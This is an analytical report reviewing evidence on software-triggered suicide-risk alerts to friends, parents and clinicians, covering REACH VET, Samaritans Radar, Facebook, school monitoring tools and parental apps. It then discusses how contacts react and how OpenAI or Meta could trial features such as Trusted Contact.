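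The VA had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by December 2025, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Congress has encouraged it to keep using predictive models, although critics object to how the programme treats women. The VA's original model failed to flag 98% of the patients who died by suicide, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* presents a new version with 650 predictors, but neither evaluation of outcomes covers it.

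REACH VET is the best evidence that acting on a software flag can reduce suicide attempts. But in that program, clinicians who could see the patient's history acted on the flags.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that offers emotional support to people in distress, tried alerting friends instead. In late October 2014 it launched Radar, an app for Twitter users who wanted to look out for the people they followed. The app scanned those people's posts for phrases that suggested distress. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post and advice on how to reach out, as Samaritans explained at the launch.

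The app scanned people's posts without their agreement, and they did not know who had signed up. By 30 October, Radar was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, a petition against it. Responsible Data quotes the reply of the charity's director of communications, who said that subscribers could see the posts anyway and that Radar gave them "a second chance to see a call for help".

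That was true, but seeing a post among hundreds of others is very different from getting an email that singles it out. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that critics feared bullies would sign up to learn when their targets were "especially down". Others mocked the app's false alarms. Samaritans said people also worried that users would censor their own posts, making Twitter less safe for those who went there for support.

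Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, just over a week after launch, and apologised a week later. It later closed the app permanently and deleted the data, according to Civil Society. In December, the UK's data protection regulator concluded that Radar had not complied with the Data Protection Act. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the regulator's letter.

Nobody measured whether Radar's emails led anyone to get in touch or prevented any suicide attempts. The episode does offer evidence about consent, because people objected to a system in which anyone could sign up to receive alerts about their distress. Trusted Contact avoids that problem because the user picks the contact, but alerts to parents avoid it only in part. OpenAI and Meta can't use Samaritans' defence that the posts were already public, because a friend or parent would not otherwise have seen the chat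 or search.

### Facebook's detection system

Facebook at first relied on users to report worrying posts by their friends. In March 2017 it used AI to make such reports easier, according to its *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (2017). That November it announced software that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in posts and live videos, even if no one has reported them. The software also helps reviewers handle the most concerning reports first, according to *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Facebook, 2017).

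A trained reviewer then reads the post. If the reviewer thinks the person is at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. In serious cases, it may ask the local authorities to check on them. A friend who reports a post also gets advice on how to help. Facebook's staff had much the same reason for this as OpenAI has for Trusted Contact. Pawson, Muriello and colleagues write in *Ethics and artificial intelligence* that hearing from people who care is one of the best ways to prevent suicide. Yet when the software detected a post, Facebook left it to the person at risk to contact a friend.

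The company has published counts of how often it involved the emergency services:

- In November 2017 it reported more than 100 wellness checks, in which first responders visit a person to see whether they are safe, over the previous month.
- By September 2018 the total had passed 1,000, according to Facebook (2018).
- Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later said that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year, as Advisory Board (2019) reports.

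These counts would rise if the software got better, but also if Facebook lowered its threshold or covered more posts. They don't show what happened to the people after the visit. A New York Times review of police reports on four cases suggested that the system did not always work as intended.

Facebook left out the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details, when it introduced the system. If it had started in randomly chosen regions, it could have compared hospital visits for suicide attempts between regions with and without the system. It doesn't appear to have published any such comparison. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes the effects of police involvement as unknown.

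### School monitoring software

American schools have the most experience with alerts based on private writing. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, identified 14 companies that monitor what students write, search for or post. Twelve said they monitor around the clock, ten said they use AI to flag activity, and six said people review the flags.

Gaggle, one of the 14, covers about 6 million students in 1,500 school districts. Its software scans school accounts and devices, and its employees review whatever the software flags. If they think the problem may be serious, they alert the school. In Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of students were the subject of an alert within a year, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). A counsellor there said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, and many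 parents had no idea their child was struggling.

#### False alarms and privacy breaches

Human review doesn't seem to have prevented false alarms. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts over ten months, including over 200 about homework. The alerts also covered nudity and threats of violence, so this isn't the error rate for suicide risk. But the company's reviewers had already passed these alerts, which suggests that permissive review can leave most alerts wrong. EFF also criticises such software for flagging websites for spurious reasons, and says that disadvantaged, minority and LGBTQ students are often the most harmed.

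The greater damage in Vancouver came from what the alerts contained. Each linked to a screenshot of the student's writing that could be opened without a password. When reporters asked the district for records, it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, at least six of which may have revealed to staff that a student was gay or transgender. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly. OpenAI and Meta avoid this risk by leaving the student's words out of the alert, but this means parents learn less.

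Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023. An advocate had told the school board that an alert about self-harm exposed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts.

Bryan and Lurye also give rare examples of how monitoring changes what young people disclose. A student in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop when she learned about Gaggle, and the Vancouver counsellor said that students find ways around the software once they know it flags them. But a student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a monitored account because they knew staff would read them. Monitoring can therefore discourage some students from disclosing things and give others a way to ask for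 help, but nobody has counted how often each happens.

#### RAND's review and the search for outcomes

RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the evidence on the software in 2023 and interviewed school staff, parents and advocates. It found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no study that had comprehensively examined the effect on youth suicide prevention. According to K-12 Dive, RAND still considered the software potentially useful and advised districts to tell students and parents about it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't help a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

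In 2025, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared youth suicide rates in 65 counties where schools made sustained use of Beacon, a product that alerts staff to suicide risk, with rates in 1,236 other counties. The rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the 65 Beacon counties, after adjustment for demographic and regional differences.

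There are good reasons to doubt so large an effect. Beacon can help only students at schools that use it, whereas the rates cover a whole county. If half of a county's young people attended such schools, Beacon would have had to prevent about 53% of suicides among them to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. Counties that kept paying for the software through the pandemic may also have kept paying for counsellors. The study's abstract mentions no check on outcomes that Beacon should not affect, such as suicides among older adults. A check of this kind made the evaluation of the Garrett Lee Smith programme more convincing. The abstract says that causal inferences are limited. GoGuardian (2025), which sells Beacon, acknowledges this but still says the findings "strongly suggest" that such tools may help. The company may have carried out the study itself, since its summary says "We analyzed".

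Gaggle claims in its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) that it helped save 1,088 students' lives in the 2024–25 school year. Among 6 million students, that is about 18 lives per 100,000. The suicide rate for all Americans aged 10 to 24 is about 11 per 100,000 a year, and many of Gaggle's students are at the younger end of that range, where the rate is much lower. Gaggle is probably counting students who seemed to be in danger when its alerts brought them to someone's attention, most of whom would have survived anyway.

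Alongside, a chatbot for students, comes close to today's chatbot alerts. Before notifying staff, it asks the student whether it is right to be concerned. A student who says yes chooses from a list of problems. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes this procedure, but its study compares students before and after using the product, the kind of comparison that would have misled the VA.

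### Parents who receive alerts

The most detailed account of how relatives respond to an alert is *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 217 American parents who used MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's messages, searches and social media and notifies the parent of possible suicide risk. The parents completed the survey within two weeks of an alert, most of them within two days.

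About 70% of the parents opened the alert within five minutes, and 76% asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts. That second share is far higher than among the teachers in Wyman's trial, which supports the idea that people are more willing to ask when an alert names someone they love. For 32% of the parents, the alert was the first they had heard of any risk.

Most parents (62%) thought the alert had improved their relationship with the child, while about a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them. Burke and colleagues did not survey the children, who might have answered differently, or measure whether suicidal thoughts or attempts became less common.

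The parents were also an unusual group. They had paid for a monitoring app, and more than half had had suicidal thoughts themselves at some time. About two-thirds of the children were already in mental health care. Burke and colleagues excluded 73 of the 290 parents who had completed most of the survey because they were not at all concerned after reading the alert. That makes sense in a study of how parents respond to danger, but it means the results don't cover the false alarms that critics worry about most.

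### Which precedent is closest

OpenAI's and Meta's alerts to parents most resemble MMGuardian's. All three use software to examine a teenager's private activity and notify an adult who already supervises it. The survey therefore gives some reason to expect that many parents will read the alerts and talk to their child.

Trusted Contact has no close precedent. Radar also used software to alert a friend and advise them on what to say, but it let the friend sign up without the knowledge of the person at risk, whereas OpenAI asks both people for consent. Radar's failure is therefore a poor guide to whether Trusted Contact will work, and its few days of operation produced no evidence that alerting friends helps.

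No organisation behind these systems has published a trial that randomly assigned people to be covered by alerts, or measured suicide attempts after software alerted a friend or relative. REACH VET had the strongest comparison, but its clinicians could change a patient's treatment, book an appointment or write a safety plan. A friend who gets an alert can only encourage the person to seek that kind of help.

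## What can follow when the notified person makes contact

A friend who gets an alert can't change the person's treatment, but OpenAI still asks a lot of them. In its guide for trusted contacts, OpenAI suggests finding a private moment, opening gently, listening without rushing to solve anything, and asking directly about suicide if the worry remains. If the person says yes, it also suggests finding out whether they might act soon and what would help them feel safe, offering to call a helpline together, and agreeing on a time to talk again. OpenAI says to respect a refusal to talk if the person seems safe for now, and to call emergency services or a helpline if they may be in immediate danger. The contact has to judge how much danger the person is in without training and without knowing what they wrote.

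OpenAI also says that the conversation can stay general at first, and suggests "You have not seemed like yourself lately" as an opening. This could be awkward, because the user has already seen a warning that ChatGPT might notify this person and will probably guess the reason for the call. A friend who admits to receiving an alert may seem more trustworthy than one who pretends to have noticed something.

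### What worried friends and relatives do

Most people try to help when someone close to them is in severe distress. *Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping* (Nicholas, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 3,002 Australian adults. About 39% said that a relative or close friend had been in severe distress in the past year, and more than four-fifths of these respondents had offered support. But 30.5% of all respondents agreed that asking about suicide could make someone start thinking about it, and 29.4% feared that trying to help could make things worse.

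Of the myths in the survey, the belief that asking about suicide plants the idea was most consistently linked to whether people would ask and whether they would respond in ways experts advise against. Those responses include telling the person that suicide is wrong, or how much it would hurt their family. Only about 13% of eligible households took part, and people who agree to a long call about suicide may be more willing to help than most.

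People who call a crisis line about somebody else are in much the same position as a trusted contact. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2022) examines 172 such calls to the American lifeline that is now 988, all about someone the counsellor judged to be at imminent risk. About 47% of the callers were relatives and 41% were friends. Only 37% had learned of the danger face to face, while many others had learned of it from texts, phone calls or social media.

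A third of the callers agreed to contact emergency services. About 10% agreed to keep watch over the person, 8% to speak with them and 7% to take them to hospital. The true share who agreed to speak with the person may be higher, because the counsellors' form had no box for it.

Coaching such callers may help the person they are worried about. Gould and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Mishara's team in Quebec, which compared four programmes for the relatives and friends of suicidal men who had not sought help. The team followed up 131 of these relatives and friends and found that the men's suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and depressive symptoms fell in all four programmes. This is close to the theory behind alerts, because the help reached each man through somebody he knew. But the team compared the programmes only with one another, so the men might have improved without them.

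### Asking about suicide

There is little evidence that asking people about suicide gives them the idea. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies in which researchers asked people about suicide or showed them material about it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards (g = −0.13, on a scale similar to Cohen's d), and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower (odds ratio 0.71). Adolescents' suicidal thoughts fell nearly twice as much as adults'.

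The fall in suicidal thoughts is a before-and-after result, so some of it may be ordinary recovery. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues (2022), in *What's the harm in asking*, combined eight studies comparing people whom researchers asked about suicide with people they did not ask. They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury without intent to die, or distress, but caution that a firm conclusion needs more trials with a low risk of bias. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) also reports no significant harm across 13 articles. The three reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

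The results also hold for some groups that might seem fragile. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises a randomised trial of suicide screening in schools, in which pupils who answered questions about suicide were no more likely than others to report suicidal thoughts. Pupils with depression, substance use or an earlier suicide attempt who answered the questions were less distressed and reported less suicidal behaviour than similar pupils who did not. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports that repeated screening did not make later signs of suicidal thoughts more likely in younger children.

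None of these studies had a frightened relative ask about suicide. The participants had agreed to take part in research, and the researchers had worded the questions in advance. Still, if the words themselves planted the idea of suicide, they should do so in a questionnaire too. And when an alert is correct, the user has already raised the subject. The studies did not test what a relative does after hearing a yes, or how the question sounds when the person asking is angry or in tears.

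### How relatives and friends react

In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,074 people in five US states who had ever had suicidal thoughts. About three-quarters had told somebody, and two-thirds of those had told a friend, partner, parent or other relative. On average, respondents rated most kinds of confidant as neither helpful nor harmful. This could mean that most reactions made little difference, or that helpful and harmful ones cancelled out.

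These respondents had also chosen whom to tell and when. With an alert, adults don't choose the timing, and teenagers choose neither the timing nor the person, so reactions to an alert could well be worse.

Interviews give a better idea of which reactions hurt. For *An interpretive phenomenological inquiry of family and friend reactions to suicide disclosure*, Frey, Jan and Cerel interviewed 40 people who had survived a suicide attempt. When relatives or friends made stigmatising remarks or dwelt on their own feelings, the survivors took it as a sign that they were a burden. When relatives or friends avoided the subject or monitored them too closely, the survivors concluded that they had to hide their suicidal behaviour. Frey and colleagues distinguish these reactions from a third kind, in which people asked questions and showed strength.

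If Joiner is right about burdensomeness, a loving reply that makes the person feel guilty might do harm. OpenAI's guide warns contacts against saying "Think about how much it would hurt me", an understandable reply that a contact who has not read the guide may well give.

Some reactions are cruel. In *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people with comorbid depression*, people who had attempted suicide described relatives and friends as judgemental and unresponsive. One recalled collapsing outside their home while two sisters and a brother watched and laughed. By contrast, in *How do group workers respond to suicidal behavior*, suicidal girls in Dutch secure care felt less distressed when staff listened calmly, stayed near and did not punish them. Trusting a staff member also made them more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts.

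In a survey of 74 American suicide attempt survivors, those who had disclosed more reported better reactions from their families, and those who reported better reactions tended to have milder depression. But people with milder depression may also remember their families' reactions more favorably.

Research on people who disclose a sexual assault is more extensive and describes bad reactions in more detail. In *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support*, women reported more positive than negative reactions. The most common negative reactions were trying to take control, getting excessively angry, and telling the woman to get on with her life. Women who received more of these reactions also felt less supported. Disclosing suicidal thoughts is different from disclosing an assault, but a parent who receives an alert could also try to take control, for example by confiscating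 their child's phone.

Hostility may matter more than a lack of warmth. *Perceived Family Support, Depression, and Suicidal Ideation among People Living with HIV/AIDS* reports a survey of 292 people in Nepal. Those who had a lot of negative interaction with their families had 5.58 times the odds of suicidal thoughts (confidence interval 2.08 to 14.96), while the other two kinds of family support the survey measured had no significant link. The interval is wide, and suicidal thoughts can also cause conflict at home. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a company would do more good by keeping alerts away from hostile relatives than by prompting lukewarm ones to be kinder.

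### Contacts who add to the danger

The worst case is an alert to the person causing the distress. An alert to an abusive parent reveals that the child has been confiding in something outside the family's control, and gives the parent a respectable reason to take the phone away. The child may then lose the only place they could talk.

A non-abusive parent may not help either. *How many times did I not want to live a life* cites a study of 487 men who had disclosed sexual abuse while they were still children. About 57% said their mothers believed them, but only 29% felt supported. Among those who told somebody else, 79% said the person believed them and 34% felt supported. These men disclosed abuse, not suicidal thoughts, but a suicide alert can lead to the same conversation because a parent will want to know why.

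An adult may face a similar problem with a controlling partner, who could insist on being the contact or become dangerous years after being chosen. Removing the partner may not be private, since OpenAI's guide explains to contacts what it means if they are notified that someone has removed them. A user who fears the partner's reaction might keep them as the contact and stop confiding in ChatGPT.

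The questions that follow an alert may endanger a gay or transgender teenager. Even if the alert doesn't include the chat, a teenager who is distressed because they are hiding their sexuality or gender identity still has to answer a worried parent. They can lie, or they can come out when they are least able to cope with rejection. A parent who searches the phone may also find out before the teenager has decided whether to tell them.

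### Emergency calls and the police

OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, but an alert can lead to an emergency response. Under 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026), a counsellor may judge a person to be at imminent risk based on someone else's report that the person has expressed both a desire and an intent to die, if the person also has the capability to act on it. A friend who has received an alert could make such a report without having read any of the conversation.

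In the calls that Gould and colleagues studied, the caller or the counsellor contacted emergency services 58% of the time. The share depended heavily on who was calling and what they knew:

| | Calls | Calls in which someone contacted emergency services |
|---|---|---|
| Caller was a relative | 80 | 43% |
| Caller was a friend | 70 | 71% |
| Caller had learned of the danger face to face | 63 | 44% |
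| Caller had learned of it another way | 87 | 68% |
| No suicide attempt in progress | 63 | 37% |
| Counsellor could not tell | 78 | 67% |
| Attempt in progress | 31 | 81% |

Someone who has just received an alert often resembles the callers most likely to involve the emergency services. The contact may be a friend, and has learned of the danger from a screen without knowing what is happening now. A company that withholds details to protect the user's privacy may therefore make a police visit more likely. The 58% doesn't predict how often alerts will lead to emergency involvement, though, because these callers were worried enough to ring a crisis line and the counsellors judged every case to be urgent.

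When people at imminent risk call for themselves, somebody contacts emergency services in about 46% of cases. Gould and colleagues point out that counsellors can often calm these callers enough during the call that they no longer need an emergency response, which counsellors can't do through a third party. The people whom others call about may also already be in greater danger. Even so, the comparison is a reason to connect the user directly with a counsellor where possible, as Holly Wilcox proposes.

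Emergency responses to 988 calls are rare. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) reports that one group of centres dispatched emergency services in 2.0% of almost two million calls between 2019 and 2023. When these centres judged that a call involved imminent risk, they sent help with the person's agreement in 25% of cases and without it in another 25%. In a further 8%, responders could not find the person. Centres record and handle such calls differently, and in a 2007 sample, the dispatch rate ranged from 0.5% of calls at one centre to 8.5% at another.

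Counsellors rarely learn how an emergency visit ended. Of the 45 calls in which a counsellor contacted emergency services about someone other than the caller, the counsellor knew that responders had set out in 36, found the person in 20 and taken them to hospital in 10, and that the hospital had admitted them in one. These numbers reflect missing information more than failed visits. An AI company would also find it hard to learn whether a welfare check had helped.

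The number a contact dials can change what happens next. A call to 911 brings an emergency service, often the police. In Gould's study, counsellors contacted a mobile crisis team in 28% of calls, and 41% of calls led only to steps that did not involve the emergency services. Listing 988 first in the notice might prevent some police visits when American contacts are worried but see no immediate danger.

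### Hospital admission

An emergency call can end in hospital treatment against the person's will, as it did for 72 students after school alerts in Polk County. It is hard to tell whether such admissions prevent suicide, because doctors admit the people they consider most at risk.

Suppose doctors admit patients who would otherwise have a 20% chance of attempting suicide within a year, and send home patients whose chance is 4%. If admission cut the risk by a quarter, 15% of the admitted patients would still make an attempt, almost four times the rate among those sent home, even though admission had helped them. The records would look the same if the admitted patients' risk had been 12% and a frightening stay had raised it to 15%. A better study would compare similar patients assigned by chance to doctors who admit readily or to doctors who rarely do.

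The trial by Wharff and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. Teenagers who had come to an emergency department because of suicide risk received either usual care or a 60- to 90-minute session with their parents. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* reports that 38% of those who had the family session were hospitalised, compared with 68% of those who received usual care. Suicidal thoughts ended up much the same in both groups, so the lower admission rate did not appear to make them worse. But the emergency psychiatrists knew which families had had the session, which may have influenced whom they sent home, and the review gives no result for suicide attempts.

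Taking someone to hospital also does not guarantee effective treatment afterwards. The same review covers five trials of special programmes for young people in emergency departments. The two that counted suicide attempts found no reduction, with three attempts against one in the first trial and four against five in the second. The trials compared these programmes with ordinary emergency care, so the results do not mean that going to hospital is useless. But several parents in the first trial struggled to get a follow-up appointment within two months, partly because of long waiting lists, so a parent who responds well to an alert may still be unable to get their child into treatment.

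### Do alerts stop people from disclosing?

Drapeau cites a 2023 Pew and Ipsos poll of 5,052 American adults, in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that someone would force them to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. A far smaller share of calls leads to an emergency response, so a rare event may be deterring many people from seeking help. AI companies could face the same problem even if they send few alerts. However, the poll measured concern, not how many people kept quiet because of it.

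Teenagers give similar reasons for keeping suicidal thoughts to themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents from racial minorities disclosed such thoughts less often than white adolescents, mainly because they feared negative reactions and did not want anyone to intervene.

Cheryl King, who developed the Youth-Nominated Support Team, ran a randomised trial to test whether expecting a follow-up changes what teenagers disclose. Her team recruited 245 teenagers who had come to an emergency department for medical care. Before completing a questionnaire about suicide risk, 112 learned that a member of staff would follow up in person, while the other 133 had no such follow-up. The teenagers who expected a follow-up reported slightly more suicidal thoughts, though the difference could easily be due to chance (d = 0.13, −0.12 to 0.38). King's team had expected them to disclose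 less. If the prospect of a follow-up made teenagers hide suicidal thoughts, the average effect was probably small.

The results differed by family income. Among teenagers whose families received public assistance, those who expected a follow-up reported less aggressive and delinquent behaviour. Among teenagers whose families did not, those who expected a follow-up reported more suicidal thoughts. The review of emergency department programmes interprets the trial as a sign that poorer teenagers may be reluctant to disclose distress. But the clear difference in suicidal thoughts was an increase among better-off teenagers, some of whom may have wanted the attention. King's team compared several measures across subgroups, so either difference could also be due to chance.

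The follow-up in this trial was a 20-minute meeting with trained research staff, which is much less threatening than a message to a parent. The result makes it less likely that teenagers would stop disclosing just because a person would respond, but they might still say less if they knew a parent would find out.

The losses could be large relative to the number of alerts. In the earlier example of a million users, 30 of the 1,500 people at risk had a contact, and the software flagged 24 of them. If 10 of the 30 stopped confiding in the chatbot, the company would send about 16 correct alerts instead of 24. Those 10 people would also miss any helpline links or encouragement to call a friend that the chatbot would have given them. Adults who haven't set up a contact have no such reason to hold back, unless they misunderstand how the feature works.

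### The strain on notified people

Worried friends and relatives often need support themselves. Gould and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Mishara's team examined 321 calls from people concerned about someone else. A quarter of the calls focused on the caller's own feelings.

Some people who receive alerts will have their own history of suicidal thoughts, as more than half of the parents in the MMGuardian survey did. *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt* examines whether a person's suicide or suicide attempt raises the risk of suicidal behaviour among their relatives, friends and acquaintances. Learning that a friend has talked about suicide is a much milder experience, but it could still be hard on someone who accepted the role because they had been bereaved by suicide.

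OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for the user's safety. That may be little comfort to a friend who slept through an alert, or who called, believed the user was fine, and later learned of an attempt. Without the alert, the friend could have truthfully said they did not know the user might be in danger.

Guilt and fear can also lead the contact to call every few hours or demand constant proof that the user is all right. Frey's interviewees saw such monitoring as a reason to hide. Supporting the contact after an alert, for example with a call from a trained person, might therefore protect the user too.

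### How far consent, choice and warnings help

OpenAI can answer each of these objections, at least for adults, by pointing to the user's consent. But the user gave that consent while calm, before the crisis in which the contact is notified. They also agreed to have one person told, yet OpenAI advises a contact who can't reach the user to consider asking another trusted person to check on them, so someone the user would never have chosen may find out.

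Letting users choose the contact is probably the strongest safeguard. OpenAI recommends someone the user can be honest with, who is usually reachable and who will respond with care. Most adults should be able to avoid choosing an abusive or hostile relative. But this safeguard offers little protection to someone whose partner picks the contact for them, and a user may misjudge how a kind friend will behave in a panic.

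A short notice keeps the rest of what the user told ChatGPT private. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* reproduces a brief template that names the user and mentions a detected conversation, but leaves the user free to decide how much to explain. However, a short notice also leaves the contact uncertain, which seems to lead people to call the emergency services. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without revealing the user's words by stating when the conversation took place and whether the reviewers saw signs of immediate danger.

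The warning to the user gives them a chance to tell the contact themselves, and some probably would. In the interviews for *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping*, nine participants had told trusted people about suicidal thoughts or urges as a way of coping, often despite shame and worry about burdening them. A user who calls first can choose the words and tone. The warning helps less if the user is too distressed to call or now dreads the contact's reaction.

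Teenagers have fewer of these protections and, most importantly, cannot choose who is contacted. It makes sense to treat parents differently from friends, because a parent is legally responsible for the child, usually lives with them, and can arrange treatment or stay up with them all night. For a teenager with a safe home, a parent may well be the best person to tell.

But the same rule applies to teenagers who are afraid of their parents. When a teenager describes violence or threats at home, OpenAI's and Meta's reviewers could hold back an alert or send it to another adult. Instagram's search alerts don't allow this, because search terms contain no information about the person who will receive the alert.

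## The outcome evidence a deployer should produce

No company has shown whether its alerts change how many people attempt suicide, and no trial of AI-triggered alerts to friends or relatives appears to be registered. OpenAI and Meta are well placed to run one, because they already decide which users see which messages and could do so at random. The main thing they lack is access to health and death records.

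### Which measures count

The table ranks seven possible measures, with the weakest evidence of benefit at the top.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | How often the system acts | The count rises if the company lowers its threshold |
| Alerts read | Whether the notice reached someone | The reader may do nothing |
| Contact made | Whether a friend or relative acted | The conversation may go badly |
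| User's own report of help or harm | How the user experienced the alert | Those who fared worst may not reply |
| Suicidal ideation | Whether suicidal thoughts eased | Users may answer more guardedly after an alert |
| Suicide attempts | Whether dangerous behaviour fell | Records miss people who never sought care |
| Deaths by suicide | Whether lives were saved | Deaths are too rare for most trials to detect a difference |

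An early measure can replace a later one only if changing the first reliably changes the second. Past studies give little reason to expect that. In Reger and colleagues' study of veterans, those who got caring letters used more outpatient mental health care but attempted suicide about as often as those who didn't. QPR made school staff much more confident but hardly more likely to ask students about suicide. Alerts can also have effects that a count of check-ins would miss, such as making users stop confiding in the chatbot.

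A company should collect users' own reports, even though they can't show that alerts prevent suicide attempts. These reports may be the only sign of a confrontation that frightened someone but didn't put them in hospital.

Measuring suicidal ideation takes care because the questions may affect people. The trial of caring texts in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* uses short, repeated surveys, which tend to pick up more suicidal thoughts than questionnaires that ask people to look back. One of its three groups gets the texts without the monthly surveys, to separate the effect of the texts from that of the surveys. When answers are worrying, staff review the case and, where appropriate, contact the person. A trial of alerts would need the same safeguard, although this would give the comparison group some extra help, making any benefit of alerts harder to detect.

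The best main outcome is suicide attempts, fatal and non-fatal combined. If alerts brought help sooner, some people who would have died might survive, and counting only non-fatal attempts would then make a life-saving feature look harmful. The researchers should also report deaths separately, even if there are too few to compare.

### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each arm of a trial is:

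n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the expected share of the comparison group that has the outcome, and p₂ is the expected share in the group with alerts. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

Suppose that 7.8% of the comparison group would attempt suicide within a year, as in the veterans' study, and that alerts cut this by a fifth, to 6.24%. Then:

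n = 7.84 × (0.0719 + 0.0585) ÷ 0.0156² ≈ 4,200

That number is manageable, but it assumes that everyone in one arm has alerts and nobody in the other does. If a company only invites people to enrol, many will ignore the invitation, and a few in the other arm will find the feature themselves. Suppose the invitation raises enrolment by 5 percentage points. A 20% reduction among those extra enrollees becomes a 1% reduction in the whole invited group (0.05 × 20%). The difference is 20 times smaller, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the trial needs about 400 times as many people.

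The table gives the number per arm for a 20% reduction among people who enrol:

| Expected outcome within a year | Everyone in one arm enrols | Invitation raises enrolment by 25 points | Invitation raises enrolment by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% attempt suicide | 4,200 | 72,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.5% die by suicide | 70,000 | 1.2 million | 31 million |
| 14 in 100,000 die by suicide | 2.5 million | 44 million | 1.1 billion |

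The suicide rate in the last row is close to that of the general American population. A trial among ordinary users would need 5 million people to detect a fall in deaths, even with perfect enrolment. The six trials that Skopp and colleagues pooled had a total of 6,218 participants, less than a twentieth of the number needed even at the very high rate in the middle row.

A 20% reduction may also be optimistic. Enrolling helps only if the software detects a later crisis and the contact responds well, so the average enrollee will benefit less than someone whose friend calls.

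### Inviting a random share of users

An encouragement trial would suit Trusted Contact, because few people seem to know about the feature. OpenAI could send a clear invitation to a random share of users and help them set the feature up. Everyone else could still use it, so the trial would not deny anyone an alert.

The invitations should go to users who have recently talked about suicidal thoughts but are not in immediate danger. Their risk is higher than the average user's, so the trial can be smaller, and they have time to choose someone and wait for that person to accept. OpenAI should first run a short pilot to find which invitation persuades the most people to enrol. If the invitation raised enrolment by 25 percentage points instead of 5, the trial would need about one twenty-fifth as many users.

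The main analysis has to compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not they enrolled, to avoid the kind of bias seen in Vaiva's trial of telephone calls. Suppose 7.80% of the uninvited group and 7.72% of the invited group attempt suicide, a difference of 0.08 percentage points. If the invitation raised enrolment by 5 points, researchers can divide 0.08 by 0.05 to estimate that attempts fell by about 1.6 points among the people it persuaded to enrol. This assumes that the invitation affected attempts only through enrolment, which would be false if it also reminded people who never enrolled to call a friend. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies both the estimate and the width of its confidence interval by 20, so it doesn't make a small trial more informative.

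Companies routinely randomize which messages users see, and an ethics committee might well accept this without individual consent. Linking a user's account to hospital records is far more intrusive and should normally require permission. OpenAI should ask every user for this permission in the same words before assigning the groups. If it asked afterwards, invited users might agree more or less often than others, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

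If 5% of those asked agreed to take part, a trial with 72,000 people per arm would require asking about 2.9 million users. That is a lot of people to approach about such a sensitive subject, but it is possible for a service on which more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 1.8 million people per arm would require asking more than 70 million, which is not realistic for a high-risk group.

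The veterans' study avoided this problem because the VA held the health records itself. The VA classified the evaluation as non-research, so the team needed neither individual consent nor ethics board approval, and it never contacted the veterans for the analysis. An AI company has no comparable role in its users' medical care. By contrast, the caring-texts trial shows people a seven-minute video and requires them to answer ten true-or-false questions correctly before they can join. A company could use a shorter form but keep a few questions, especially on who will see the records and whether refusing affects access to the feature.

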